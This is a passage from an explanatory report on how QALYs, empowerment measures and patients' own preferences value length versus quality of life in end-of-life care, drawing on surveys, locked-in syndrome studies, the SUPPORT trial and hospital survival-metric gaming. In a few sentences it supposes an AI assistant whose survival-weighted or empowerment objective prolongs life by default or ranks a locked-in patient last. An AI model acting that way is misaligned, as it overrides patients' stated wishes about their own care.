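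These respondents were members of the public judging other people's deaths, and Kenny and colleagues do not know whether the respondents would want the same for themselves. But Kenny and colleagues note that an earlier experiment with cancer patients found three similar groups, one favouring palliative care, one favouring longer life and one willing to trade between the two.

In a Dutch study, independence mattered more to participants than an extra year and a half of life. In *What matters most to older adults in treatment decision making*, Hanewinkel, van der Wal-Huisman and colleagues (2025) asked 333 visitors to a fair for people over 50 to imagine having a life-threatening illness. Living two years instead of six months added 0.46 points, while living in a nursing home subtracted 1.19, severe memory problems 1.16, severe pain 0.82 and depending on others for care 0.76.

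The formula above implies that 68% of people would choose six months of independence over two years in a nursing home if nothing else differed. That average again combines two groups. In the larger group, 76% would choose the six months of independence, while in the smaller group (22.4% of the sample), 66% would choose the two years. The smaller group still cared about how life feels, since severe pain lowered an option's score by nearly twice as many points as the extra 18 months raised it.

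The Dutch points cannot be converted into months of life at a constant rate. Compared with living six months, living two years added 0.46 points, but living five years added only 0.17, which was not a statistically significant difference. Avoiding a nursing home would be worth nearly four years of life only if each extra month kept the value implied by the two-year figure. Hanewinkel and colleagues suggest, partly from participants' comments, that people doubted how good the later years would be.

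*Preferences for End-of-Life Care Among Patients With Terminal Cancer in China* found the same pattern in a choice experiment that measured preferences in money. Patients would pay about $38,900 for a very good quality of life instead of a poor one, $35,300 to live ten months longer and $27,600 to live sixteen months longer. The margins of error are wide enough that the order of these amounts could be due to chance. Still, neither experiment supports the QALY's assumption that value rises in proportion to time.

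### Patients who keep their years

Some seriously ill patients would give up little or none of their remaining life for better health. Researchers at five American academic medical centres used time trade-off questions to survey 1,438 inpatients so ill that about half could expect to die within six months. On average, the patients considered a year in their current health equal to 8.8 months in excellent health, a quality weight of 0.73. But 34.8% would not give up any time for excellent health, while 9.0% would prefer two weeks or less in excellent health to a year in their current health. Tsevat and colleagues (1998) later found that many very old inpatients would also give up little time.

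This doesn't necessarily contradict the 72% in GAP70+ who put quality first, because the questions were different. The GAP70+ patients wanted to maintain the quality of life they had. The inpatients were asked whether they would accept a shorter life in exchange for a better quality of life, and many declined. A person who is attached to life as it is could give both answers.

Peasgood and colleagues recorded the reasons Australian volunteers gave for keeping years in poor health. They wanted more time with the people they loved, hoped for a medical breakthrough, or believed that life had value in itself. Some who gave up years did so because they feared being a burden, which is a concern about other people rather than their own quality of life.

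### Patients, doctors and healthy people

Patients often accept more toxic treatment for a small gain than their doctors would. *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 studies of both groups' preferences. In one, 456 breast cancer patients and 175 doctors said how much extra survival would make six months of chemotherapy worthwhile.

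| Extra survival | Patients who would accept | Doctors who would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 42% | 18% |
| 2 months | 57% | 37% |
| 6 months | 79% | 86% |
| 12 months | 93% | 97% |
| 24 months | 96% | 97% |

Patients were far more willing than doctors to accept treatment when the gain was tiny, and slightly less willing when it was six months or more. A lung cancer study found the same pattern. For one extra month, 46% of patients and 14% of doctors wanted maintenance treatment, compared with 88% and 100% for an extra year. The doctors largely agreed about how much benefit was enough, but some patients would take treatment for almost any benefit and others would refuse it even for a large one.

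In one study, healthy people weighed longer life against side effects more like health professionals than like patients. Krammer and Heinzerling (2014), in *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment*, offered all three groups a choice between 16 weeks of life with moderate side effects and 8 weeks with mild ones. Among patients with melanoma, 44% chose the 16 weeks, compared with 26% of healthy people and 17% of health professionals. QALY weights come from the general public, so if healthy people are more willing than patients to give up time, the weights will undervalue survival for people who are already ill.

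Patients are sometimes more willing than doctors to give up length of life. In an Australian study in Zhang and colleagues' review, patients with rectal cancer would give up 34% of their remaining life to avoid an operation that leaves a permanent stoma, while surgeons and other doctors would give up 14%. Patients would also give up more than doctors to avoid chemotherapy and radiotherapy. In another study of bowel cancer, patients were more willing than doctors to make sacrifices under the time trade-off but less willing under the standard gamble, so the method alone can change which group appears more willing.

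Patients choosing between radiation doses have also accepted a shorter life expectancy. Martin, Banks and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment decision-making and quality of life versus length of life preferences*, describe a Dutch study of 119 men with early prostate cancer. Among the older men, 86% chose the lower dose to reduce the risk of severe bowel and urinary problems, although it was predicted to shorten their lives by about a year. Among the younger men, who stood to lose up to four years, 59% chose the lower dose.

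Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for patients' greater tolerance of drug treatment. Patients may expect to do better than average, and those who have been through a treatment tend to view it favorably. If the first explanation is right, some patients who accept chemotherapy for one extra month are really accepting it for the chance of many more months.

### Do preferences last, and does thinking help?

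Fried, Van Ness and colleagues (2007) note in *Changes in Preferences for Life-Sustaining Treatment Among Older Persons with Advanced Illness* that doctors and researchers have made conflicting assumptions about how treatment preferences change during a serious illness. In the German survey, 13% of people over 70 put length first, compared with 26% of those in their sixties, which suggests that length becomes less important with age. But 25% of people whose cancer had been diagnosed at the most advanced stage put length first, compared with 11% of those diagnosed at the earliest, which suggests that length becomes more important as illness worsens. These figures compare different people, and only repeated interviews with the same patients can establish that anyone changed their mind. Kenny and colleagues cite studies in which patients' preferences about where to be cared for and where to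 die changed as their disease progressed.

Rubin, Buehler and colleagues (2019), in *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support*, tested whether careful thought changes patients' answers, as it should if those answers are only gut reactions. They randomly assigned 199 seriously ill inpatients to two groups. One group had to answer at once while holding a five-digit number in memory, which makes reasoning hard. The other had to wait at least a minute before answering and then explain the answer.

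| | Immediate answer | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Would accept a feeding tube | 42% | 44% |
| Would accept antibiotics for a serious infection | 39% | 43% |
| Would accept a breathing tube | 59% | 60% |
| Would accept a tracheostomy (long-term breathing tube in the neck) | 37% | 41% |
| Prefer low-intensity care overall | 30% | 45% |

Deliberation barely changed the four specific decisions. It moved people towards low-intensity care as a general approach, but the statistical evidence for that shift is borderline.

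Deliberation also did not bring choices into line with values. Among patients who had said that needing constant care would be as bad as death or worse, 32% of those who deliberated accepted a tracheostomy that would leave them needing such care, compared with 10% of those who answered at once. The comparison included only 46 patients, and the difference could be due to chance. A minute's reflection is also much less than a patient and family usually have. But the result counts against the idea that a patient who refuses treatment quickly would have accepted it on reflection.

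### One rate for different people

Any measure that ranks the two plans in the invented case implies how many months of intensive care one month at home is worth. Comfort care ranks higher if the answer is more than 2.4. Summing bits gives 2, which favors intensive care, and the quality weights give 2.75, which favors comfort care.

The Australian groups would disagree on the same choice if intensive care meant 12 months in hospital and comfort care meant 5 months at home with some usual activities. This extrapolates beyond the survey's results, since no one in it spent more than four months as an inpatient.

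| | Intensive care | Comfort care |
|---|---|---|
| Survival group | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Quality-of-life group | −1.2 | 2.5 |
| Palliative care group | −24 | −2.0 |

For the survival group, a month at home is worth only 1.5 months in hospital, so the longer life is worth much more to them. For the other two groups, no amount of extra time in hospital can make up for losing the months at home. The palliative care group's total for comfort care is negative only because it leaves out the value they placed on palliative care itself, which was worth about six good months to them. Neither the QALY nor empowerment accounts for a preference about the kind of care.

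An average rate for trading length of life against quality can still be reasonable for a body like NICE, which has to apply one rate to a whole population, but it is a poor guide to what one patient should do. A doctor could remove much of the error by using the patient's own quality weights instead of the public's. This would not help with patients who will accept a bad state of health only for a limited time.

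The rate at which an empowerment objective trades length of life against quality is harder to correct, because it comes from a model of what the person can do rather than what the person wants. It can also be wrong in either direction. If the patients in GAP70+ faced the invented case, goal-based power with death modelled as a lasting state would choose intensive care for the 506 who put quality first. Summed bits with a discount of 6% a month would choose comfort care for the 59 who wanted more time.

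## Can a life with very few options be a good one?

Some people who can influence almost nothing around them say their lives are good. The best-studied are people with locked-in syndrome, who are fully conscious but can move little more than their eyes. In the largest survey, 72% of those analysed called themselves happy, although nearly half of the people invited did not reply. Both empowerment and the public's quality weights can give such a life a value close to that of death.

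### What locked-in patients report

The usual cause is a stroke in the brainstem that cuts the brain's connection to the muscles and leaves thought intact. In the classic form, a person can blink and move their eyes up and down. Some people keep or recover a little more movement, for example in a finger, while others lose even their eye movements. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, can lead to the same state.

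For *A survey on self-assessed well-being* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues wrote to 168 members of a French association for people with locked-in syndrome. They asked patients to rate their lives on a scale from +5, the best period of their life before the syndrome, to −5, their worst period ever. Ninety-one people replied (54%), and 65 answered enough questions for the analysis. Of these, 47 (72%) rated their lives at 0 or higher, with a median of +3. The other 18 (28%) rated theirs below 0, with a median of −4.

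Of the 59 people who answered a question about euthanasia, four (7%) wanted it. But 58% did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, including about half of the happy group. Bruno and colleagues admit that this complicates the patients' statements of happiness, but someone can value the life they have without wanting doctors to bring them back to a worse one.

The share of the 168 patients who were happy could be anywhere from 28%, if everyone left out of the analysis was unhappy, to 89%, if they were all happy. Bruno and colleagues think most of the biases inflated the ratings. Patients who skipped the quality-of-life questions had more pain than those who answered, and many patients needed a carer's help to reply.

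Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues surveyed members of the same association in 2007 and again in 2013 for *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (2015). Of the 197 people who received the first questionnaire, 67 returned it, and 39 of those returned the second. Thirty people rated their lives both times, and 21 of them gave the same or a higher rating the second time. The one person among them who had wanted euthanasia in 2007 no longer did, but 8 of the 23 who had wanted resuscitation had changed their minds.

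Ratings were more evenly split among Polish patients with ALS. For *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life* (2019), Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues tried to reach 103 patients through their carers and interviewed 19. Eleven rated their lives above 0 and eight below. All 17 who breathed through a tube in the windpipe said they would choose it again, although 12 of them had first received it in an emergency. Patients in Poland have no legal way to stop this treatment, which gave them a reason to accept it.

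Surveys of locked-in ALS patients also miss most of the people who refused a breathing machine. Aust, Linse and colleagues (2022) note in *Quality of life and mental health in the locked-in-state* that most of these people die within two to five years of their first symptoms. The surveys are good evidence that some people live well in this condition for years, but they can't be used to estimate a newly paralysed patient's chance of doing so.

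### Brain implants

A brain implant can give a paralysed person far more options. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with ALS who could no longer speak intelligibly but could still move his eyes and, slightly, his neck. Electrodes in his brain picked up his attempts to speak, and a computer turned them into text. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and communicated at an average of 56 words a minute, compared with 6.3 using his head-controlled mouse.

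The man, Casey Harrell, says in Harrell and Card's *Living life through a brain-computer interface* that before the implant, an assistant painstakingly translated a tiny part of what he wanted to say. Now he can read to his daughter and help her with problems at school, and he cannot imagine his life without the device. The technology is still improving. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) reports that a former singer with ALS used an implant to sing a musical scale.

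These are accounts of one or two volunteers who agreed to brain surgery, and researchers don't yet have a good way to score the benefit. In *Relational personhood*, van Balen, Ramsey and Vansteensel (2026) note that some patients report a high quality of life before they get an implant, which leaves little room for improvement. They want to measure how far patients and their families feel they see each other as full persons. In *Clinical evaluation of communication brain computer interfaces in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, Melby, Asok Kumar and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for an implant maker, identified 21 potentially relevant measures and found that none captured the whole benefit. One of them was mutual information, the quantity on which empowerment is based.

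### The disability paradox

Many people with serious disabilities report a good quality of life although outsiders expect a poor one, a finding Albrecht and Devlieger called the disability paradox in 1999. More than half of the 153 disabled people in their study rated their quality of life as good or excellent. According to *The silver linings of Parkinson's disease*, those who did seemed to draw on the abilities they still had and on new ways of coping, while those who gave lower ratings often reported pain and fatigue.

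One explanation is that people adapt, and their lives really do improve as they find new things to enjoy. Another is that their standards change, so "good" means less than it once did. A third is that outsiders are mistaken because they picture what people have lost and overlook what remains.

Changed standards are unlikely to explain all of the French results, because patients rated their present lives against their own best and worst times. Memories of those times can also change, but if locked-in patients remember their past as happier than it was, as paraplegic patients may, this would lower their ratings.

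In Bruno and colleagues' survey, patients who had been locked in for longer were happier. Adaptation would explain this, but the same pattern would appear if unhappy patients died sooner. Rousseau and colleagues knew of only two deaths in six years among their 67 patients, so deaths probably explain little of what happened during their study. But those patients had already been locked in for about seven years when the study began, so it would have missed any earlier deaths. Not everyone adapts, either. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* cites research in which some people's well-being declined for a long time after they became disabled.

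Outsiders often expect life in this condition to be very bad. In *A European survey on attitudes towards pain and end of life issues*, 56% of 3,332 conference attendees, about half of them clinicians, would not want to be kept alive in it. People who know the patient make less one-sided errors. Aust and colleagues had 15 patients answer by gaze alone, so that no carer could influence them, and asked their partners to guess the answers. On a questionnaire about the areas of life that matter most to the patient, eight partners guessed too low and six too high. They tended to underestimate how happy the happier patients were and overestimate how happy the unhappier ones were, as people would if they were guessing close to an average.

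Patients can also misjudge their own future wishes. *Ethical challenges in treatment-goal transitions in invasively ventilated ALS* describes a 44-year-old man who said he would reconsider life support if he could no longer communicate through his eye-tracking computer. By the time he developed pneumonia, he could make only unreliable sideways eye movements, and he used them to ask for intensive care.

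*A Matter of Taste*, a study of people living with ALS and a feeding tube, rejects Albrecht and Devlieger's idea that people balance the good against the bad. It argues that people asked about their quality of life name the good things they still experience, and that pain or being unable to communicate does harm by interfering with those things. Findings on speech fit this view. In the French survey, patients who had recovered no speech were more likely to be unhappy. Rousseau and colleagues found lower ratings among patients who relied on a yes-or-no code, though the difference was no longer significant after they adjusted for other factors. The kind of option seems to matter more than the number, and options that connect a person with other people seem to matter most.

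### Scoring a locked-in life

Suppose a patient can answer yes or no at each step by looking up or down. If carers act on the answer, it is worth 1 bit. Over *n* steps, the patient can give 2ⁿ different series of answers, worth up to *n* bits if each series leads to a different result. Five answers can pick out any of 32 letters and symbols, and 20 can pick out any of about a million requests.

The score therefore depends on how many future steps the formula includes and on what the carers do. If they only offer a choice of four things, the score cannot exceed 2 bits, however many answers they collect. If they ignore the signals, the score falls to 0, the same as for a dead person, unless the eye movement itself counts as a result. Goal-based power also depends on the carers. With two possible goals and carers who read the signal correctly nine times in ten, it is 0.7 bits before discounting.

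An implant can greatly raise a paralysed person's empowerment score without changing the paralysis. In a test with small on-screen targets, Harrell made selections at 2.9 bits a second with his implant, compared with 0.8 by gaze. If every selection changes something, that is up to 174 bits a minute instead of 48.

Quality weights based on members of the public imagining a health state put life with locked-in syndrome close to zero. On the 1990s UK weights, a person who is confined to bed and cannot wash, dress or carry out usual activities scores 0.03, even with no pain or anxiety. Moderate pain lowers the score to −0.10. *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome* found that 49% of its 51 patients said they had pain, and most of those with pain did not tell staff.

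The next table compares two imagined patients with the same paralysis. One has no pain or anxiety, is close to other people, feels fairly secure, and gets a good deal of enjoyment and a little achievement from life. The other has moderate pain and anxiety, and little in life except some attachment to others. Neither has any autonomy on ICECAP-A. For the patients' own ratings, the table uses the medians of the happy and unhappy groups in Bruno and colleagues' survey.

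| | Contented patient | Unhappy patient |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, one yes-or-no signal | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Quality weight, 1990s UK values | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| ICECAP-A score | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Own rating, from −5 to +5 | +3 | −4 |

Empowerment does not measure happiness. The contented patient and the unhappy one both have 1 bit, and an implant could give the unhappy patient hundreds of bits without relieving the pain. The quality weight ranks the two patients correctly, but it places the contented one barely above death.

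### Whose valuations should count?

Bruno and colleagues argue that such gaps cast doubt on quality weights from healthy people. Patients know what the condition is like, while the public is mostly guessing. The usual argument for using the public's weights is that the public pays for the health service and anyone might one day need it.

Switching to patients' weights would not always help patients, because the better they say their lives are, the less a cure or an implant appears to add. Suppose patients give their condition a weight of 0.8 and the public gives it 0.1. An extra year of life in that condition is worth 0.8 QALYs on the patients' weight and 0.1 on the public's. But curing the condition completely for a year adds 0.2 QALYs on the patients' weight and 0.9 on the public's.

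Decisions about treating an individual patient should follow that patient's own valuation, and the surveys are useful as information. Bruno and colleagues suggest telling newly locked-in patients that they have a considerable chance of a happy life. They also propose that patients who ask to die should wait until their well-being has settled, which may take a year. The advice is sensible, but a compulsory wait would conflict with a competent patient's right to refuse life-prolonging treatment.

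### Do QALYs undervalue disabled people's lives?

Critics say QALYs discriminate against disabled people because an extra year of life counts for less when the person's quality weight is low. *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* gives the example of a treatment that raises the chance of surviving a given period from 10% to 100%. The gain is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 QALYs for patients with a weight of 0.8, but 0.36 for patients with a pre-existing disability and a weight of 0.4. *The QALY is ableist* adds that saving a life counts as a loss when the weight is negative.

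Disability can also lower a person's QALY total by shortening life. In an example from *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination*, treatment gives a person without a disability 20 years at a quality weight of 1, or 20 QALYs, and a person with a disability 15 years at 0.8, or 12 QALYs. Of the 8-QALY difference, 5 come from the shorter life and 3 from the lower weight.

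Defenders of the QALY reply that most people would give up some of their life for better health, so a year in poor health must be worth less to them than a year in good health. *Disability, discrimination and death* makes the related point that life in one state of health can be worth living even if that state ranks below another. This answers part of the charge, but it does not help a contented patient whose weight is negative, because a negative weight implies that the patient's life is not worth living.

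Summing bits of empowerment over the years has the same bias, because an extra year adds less for someone with fewer options. An assistant that allocated scarce treatment by total bits would put the locked-in patient last, even though it would never count an extra year of that patient's life as a loss.

### Equal value of life years gained

In December 2018, the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an American organisation that assesses the value of medicines, introduced another measure, equal value of life years gained, according to O'Day and Mezzio's *Demystifying ICER's Equal Value of Life Years Gained Metric*. ICER's *Cost-Effectiveness, the QALY, and the evLY* explains that this measure gives any added year the same value for everyone, whatever their health. ICER reports it alongside the QALY. If an added year counts as 1, the treatment that yielded 0.72 or 0.36 QALYs yields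 0.90 on this measure for both groups.

In the invented case, this measure favours intensive care. Compared with comfort care, intensive care lowers the patient's quality weight from 0.55 to 0.2 for five months and then adds seven months:

5/12 × (0.2 − 0.55) + 7/12 × 1 = −0.15 + 0.58 = 0.43

The QALY calculation favoured comfort care by 0.03 QALYs. The equal-value measure protects patients whose lives the public underrates, but it also counts added months in full even when the patient finds them unbearable. ICER designed it for judging the prices of medicines, and it would be a bad guide to this patient's care.

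The patient advocacy group Partnership to Improve Patient Care also objects, in *Equal Value of Life Years Gained (evLYG)*, that the measure does not count improvements in quality of life during the added years.

Economists raise a different objection, that the alternatives to the QALY are inconsistent, which is the subject of *Logical Inconsistencies in the Health Years in Total*. Suppose drug A keeps a dying patient alive for a year at a quality weight of 0.2, and drug B does so at 0.8. If an added year of life counts as 1 whatever its quality, each drug gains 1 compared with no treatment, so B has no advantage over A. But if A is already the standard treatment, B adds no life, and switching to it gains 0.6 for better quality. With QALYs, B's advantage is 0.6 in both comparisons.

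### Limits on QALYs in the United States

American law restricts the use of QALYs but does not ban them. The main provision, section 1182(e) of the Affordable Care Act (quoted in Partnership to Improve Patient Care, 2023), forbids the federal health department to use a QALY threshold to decide coverage, payment or incentives in Medicare, the public insurance programme for people aged 65 and older and some younger disabled people. It also stops a federally funded research institute from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to recommend care. Private bodies such as ICER may still calculate and publish QALYs.

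A 2024 federal rule on disability discrimination bars any organisation that receives federal health funding from denying or limiting care by using a measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability. The health department proposed amending the rule in December 2025, but Alston & Bird's *Health Care Week in Review December 19, 2025* (2025) describes a change to the definition of disability that concerns gender dysphoria.

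A June 2025 bill would extend the ban to Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, and to federal employees' insurance, according to the tracking site congress.wiki. Another tracker, PolicyRisk, showed no recorded vote as of May 2026, and the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Disability Scoop's *Congress Weighs Strengthening Health Care Protections For People With Disabilities* reports that opponents of an earlier bill feared a wider ban would rule out every measure of value and weaken the government's position in negotiating drug prices.

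## What happens when medical institutions are judged by survival?

Many seriously ill patients who want comfort report that their care aims at prolonging life, while few who want longer life report that their care aims at comfort. Mortality statistics give hospitals a reason to keep patients alive, and at least one transplant team did so for the sake of its figures, although there is no good evidence that the practice is widespread. Routine probably matters more, because hospitals usually continue life-prolonging treatment until someone decides to stop it. An AI assistant with a survival-weighted objective would similarly favor prolonging life by default, so the hospitals' record is a useful precedent.

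### What SUPPORT found

American researchers documented unwanted treatment on a large scale in SUPPORT, the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments. They published the main results in 1995 as *A Controlled Trial to Improve Care for Seriously Ill Hospitalized Patients*. They first followed 4,301 patients with life-threatening illnesses at five teaching hospitals. Only 47% of doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid resuscitation. Of the patients who died, 38% had spent at least ten days in intensive care. Relatives reported that half of the conscious patients who died in hospital had been in moderate or severe pain at least half the time.

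The researchers then tried to improve matters in a trial with 4,804 more patients. Doctors in the intervention group received estimates of each patient's chances of survival and disability. Trained nurses talked repeatedly with patients, families and staff, found out what the patients wanted, and told the doctors. The intervention had no detectable effect on doctors' knowledge of patients' wishes about resuscitation, the timing of orders not to resuscitate, days in intensive care, pain or the use of hospital resources.

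The trial's premise was that better information would change decisions. But only 15% of the doctors said they had discussed the new information with the patient or family. *Influence of patient preferences and local health system characteristics on the place of death* (Pritchard et al., 1998) found another obstacle. The share of SUPPORT patients who died in hospital ranged from 29% to 66% across the five sites, and the patients' preferences did not explain the difference. In national data, people were more likely to die in hospital where beds were more plentiful.

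### Whose wishes go unmet

SUPPORT patients also said whether they would put longer life or comfort first, and which of the two their current care aimed at. Of those who put longer life first, 86% said their care aimed at it, compared with 41% of those who put comfort first. *Patient-reported receipt of goal-concordant care among seriously ill outpatients* (Modes, 2020), a University of Washington thesis, analysed the answers 405 outpatients gave to the same questions roughly 25 years later.

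| | Wanted longer life (87 patients) | Wanted comfort (318 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Care had the same aim | 86% | 51% |
| Care had the opposite aim | 2% | 21% |
| Did not know what their care aimed at | 12% | 28% |

Modes suggests that doctors who don't know a patient's goal default to prolonging life. Patients who want longer life then get suitable care even if no one asks what they want, whereas patients who want comfort need a doctor to find out and change course. Yet patients who had discussed their wishes with the doctor were no more likely to report that their care matched those wishes, perhaps because some of the discussions were poor.

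The 2% in the table is only two people, so the size of the contrast is uncertain. Care also followed patients' wishes to a considerable extent, since those who wanted longer life were four times as likely to say that their care aimed at it. Some of that agreement could arise because patients adjust their goals to the care they are getting.

Shah and colleagues found that the mismatch was more common in advanced cancer than in other serious illnesses, such as heart, lung or kidney failure. Their study, published in August 2025 and described in AJMC's *Many Patients With Advanced Cancer Report Care Misaligned With Their Goals* (2025), covered 1,099 people who had enrolled in a trial of advance care planning, of whom 231 had advanced cancer and 868 had other serious illnesses.

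| | Advanced cancer | Other serious illness |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred comfort | 49% | 48% |
| Said their care aimed at longer life | 51% | 35% |
| Said their care aimed at comfort | 19% | 28% |
| Of those who preferred comfort, said their care aimed at longer life | 37% | 19% |

Among the cancer patients who preferred comfort, 24% of those who reported life-extending care died within two years, compared with 15% of those who said their care matched their goal. The ASCO Post's *Survey Finds Discordance Between Treatment Preferences and Clinical Care for Advanced Cancer* gives a P value of 0.31, so a gap this large could easily arise by chance. Judging from the percentages, about 42 patients reported the mismatch and about ten of them died. Patients also weren't randomly assigned to treatments. The comparison therefore can't establish whether the unwanted treatment affected how long patients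 lived.

Shah and colleagues also did not check what treatment patients received. *Cancer avancé, quand les soins dépassent les souhaits* (2025), a review from Lausanne's university hospital (CHUV), points out that the study had no data on the type of cancer or the drugs, and that the survey made patients choose between two goals. Shah and colleagues accept that side effects could lead patients to assume that a treatment was meant to prolong life. Anne Walling, the senior author, adds in UCLA's *Many patients with advanced cancer feel their treatment is not aligned* that newer cancer treatments can often both prolong life and improve it.

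Medical notes give a less lopsided picture than patients' own reports. *Measuring Goal-Concordant Care Using Electronic Clinical Notes* divided patients' records into periods between discussions of goals. Care conflicted with the recorded goal in 22% of periods when the goal was comfort and 19% when it was longer life. The figure was highest, at 35%, when the goal was to maintain or improve function, the goal closest to empowerment.

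In *Value Placed on Comfort vs Life Prolongation Among Patients Treated With Maintenance Dialysis*, Wong, Prince and colleagues (2023) asked 933 dialysis patients what they would value if they became very ill. Of these, 48% would value comfort, 19% would value longer life, and the rest were unsure. Among the patients who later died, these wishes made little difference to how they died.

| | Valued comfort | Valued longer life or unsure |
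|---|---|---|
| Stopped dialysis before death | 38% | 30% |
| Received hospice care | 32% | 23% |
| Died in hospital | 56% | 52% |
| Had an intensive procedure in the last month | 24% | 26% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Wong and colleagues see the influence of strong defaults towards prolonging life, but some patients may have wanted the intensive care they received. Among those who valued comfort, 78% said they would want resuscitation if they had to choose that day, and 52% would want a breathing machine. They also answered the survey an average of 1.7 years before they died, so their preferences may have changed.

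### How a default decides

The default option on a form can influence what patients say they want as well as the treatment they receive. In *Default Options in Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals for End-of-Life Care* (2013), Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues gave 132 seriously ill patients one of three versions of a form for recording their goals of care. Of those whose form already had comfort care ticked, 77% chose it, compared with 61% when nothing was ticked and 43% when life extension was ticked. Patients were free to change the tick, but many apparently had no preference firm enough to override it.

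Changing a hospital's default has more modest effects. In *Default Palliative Care Consultation for Seriously Ill Hospitalized Patients*, Courtright and colleagues (2024) programmed the records system at 11 American hospitals to order a consultation with palliative care specialists unless the doctor cancelled it. The share of patients who had a consultation rose from 17% to 44%, and more patients left for hospice care, but hospital stays did not get shorter.

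### Mortality figures

Regulators often rate surgeons and hospitals by the share of patients who die within 30 days of an operation. Such a measure records only whether a patient is alive on the chosen day. If a regulator rated the hospital in the invented case on survival at six months, repeated intensive care would count as a success and comfort care as a failure, because the patient given comfort care would have died by then. At three months, both would count as successes. Classic empowerment similarly depends on the number of future steps in the formula.

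In 2014, doctors appealed to the National Quality Forum, an American body that endorses measures of healthcare quality, against two measures that count deaths after heart bypass surgery. Rebecca Aslakson of the Johns Hopkins Hospital wrote that surgeons had told palliative care colleagues to "not come until 30 days after surgery". *Appeals on CABG Surgery Measures* (Winkler, Lyzenga and colleagues, 2015) reports the developers' reply that people who choose bypass surgery expect to live much longer than 30 days. One measure counts only deaths within 30 days of surgery. The other also counts any later death before the patient leaves hospital, so delaying a death in hospital until day 31 would not improve the result on that measure.

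The clearest case of manipulation comes from Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey, where the news organisation ProPublica obtained recordings of a transplant team's meetings in 2019. A 61-year-old man had not woken up since his heart transplant in September 2018. Six of the programme's 38 heart transplant patients from 2018 had already died within a year, and a seventh death would have lowered its survival rate from 84.2% to 81.6%. The programme could have lost its Medicare funding if its rate fell too far below the expected level. The director told colleagues to keep the man alive until at least the end of June, when the next official report was due, and not to offer his family comfort care until a full year after the transplant.

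The hospital replied that excerpts from complex discussions could mislead when taken out of context. Federal inspectors later found that the programme had put patients in "immediate jeopardy", a finding the hospital partly disputed. ProPublica reported that the man died in September 2022 without waking.

If many hospitals did this, deaths should jump just after day 30. Bryan Maxwell and colleagues found a rise at about that point in records of nearly 600,000 heart operations, though their margin of error ran from day 20 to day 35. Interviewed for *Treat the patient or the data point?* (2014), Maxwell suggested that a doctor with a failing patient on day 25 might wait a few more days with the benchmark only at the back of their mind. Hua and colleagues (2017) found no such jump among bypass patients in Massachusetts and New York, two states that publish results.

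Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues (2019), in *Using a National Representative Sample*, looked for a rise in deaths after day 30 across 1.7 million surgical admissions at 158 American hospitals. They compared each hospital's death rates on days 26 to 30 with those on days 31 to 35 and found no significant increase at any of them. However, because they were running 158 tests, they required a P value of 0.00029 or less. A rank test that compares five daily rates with five others can't give a P value below about 0.008, even if every later rate is higher than every earlier one. If they ran the test as they describe it, it could not have found a significant increase at any hospital.

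The combined survival curve for all the hospitals is better evidence. It shows no visible drop around day 30, which counts against widespread delays in comfort care. A few hospitals could still be delaying it without visibly changing the combined curve.

### Reluctance to stop

Surgeons often resist stopping treatment for reasons that have little to do with ratings. Margaret Schwarze and colleagues (2012) asked 912 American surgeons about an imagined patient who has a stroke during a high-risk operation and ends up on a breathing machine. A week later, the patient and family ask to stop life support. In the survey, which the National Quality Forum received with the appeals, 63% of the surgeons said they would probably not agree.

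Surgeons were less willing to stop if their own error had caused the stroke (33%, compared with 41% when it had not). Those who would refuse were more often optimistic about the patient's future, and 80% of them were concerned that the patient could not predict what life would be like later. The argument for keeping options open is based on the same concern. Concern about performance measures was about equally common among those who would refuse (27%) and those who would agree (25%). But in a 2014 article, Schwarze and two other surgeons cite other analyses in which this concern was associated with refusal.

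Cancer doctors may have a similar leaning. *Real-world implementation of a decision aid for treatment decisions in metastatic pancreatic cancer* found that doctors' treatment preferences usually matched those of patients who went on to choose chemotherapy, but much less often matched those of patients who preferred supportive care alone. The researchers suggest that an unconscious bias towards action may be one reason. They also note that doctors rarely offered the decision aid to patients who clearly needed only supportive care, which could exaggerate the pattern.

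Families also add pressure. *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients* compares 218 patients with their relatives. When patient and relative disagreed about continuing treatment, the relative favoured it in 88.5% of cases.

### Payment per procedure

Doctors who earn money from each treatment have a reason to give more of it. *Reimbursement Policy and Androgen-Deprivation Therapy for Prostate Cancer* (Shahinian, Kuo and Gilbert, 2010) examined what happened when Medicare sharply cut its payments for hormone injections for prostate cancer. Among men unlikely to benefit, the share who got the injections fell from 38.7% in 2003 to 25.7% in 2005, while use did not fall among men with a clear medical need. Most of these men were not dying, so the study is evidence that payment affects treatment in general, not that it prolongs dying.

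Payment and survival figures can also give a hospital opposing incentives. In Newark, the hospital was absorbing the cost of the unconscious man's bed, and administrators kept asking why he had not moved to a long-term care facility. They later approved the plan to keep him in the hospital.

### Does the extra treatment buy time?

Aggressive treatment near death does not reliably prolong life. *Chemotherapy Use, Performance Status, and Quality of Life at the End of Life* (Prigerson et al., 2015) followed 312 patients whose cancer had spread despite earlier chemotherapy and whose doctors expected them to live six months at most. About half were having chemotherapy when the study began. After each death, the researchers asked a carer about the patient's last week.

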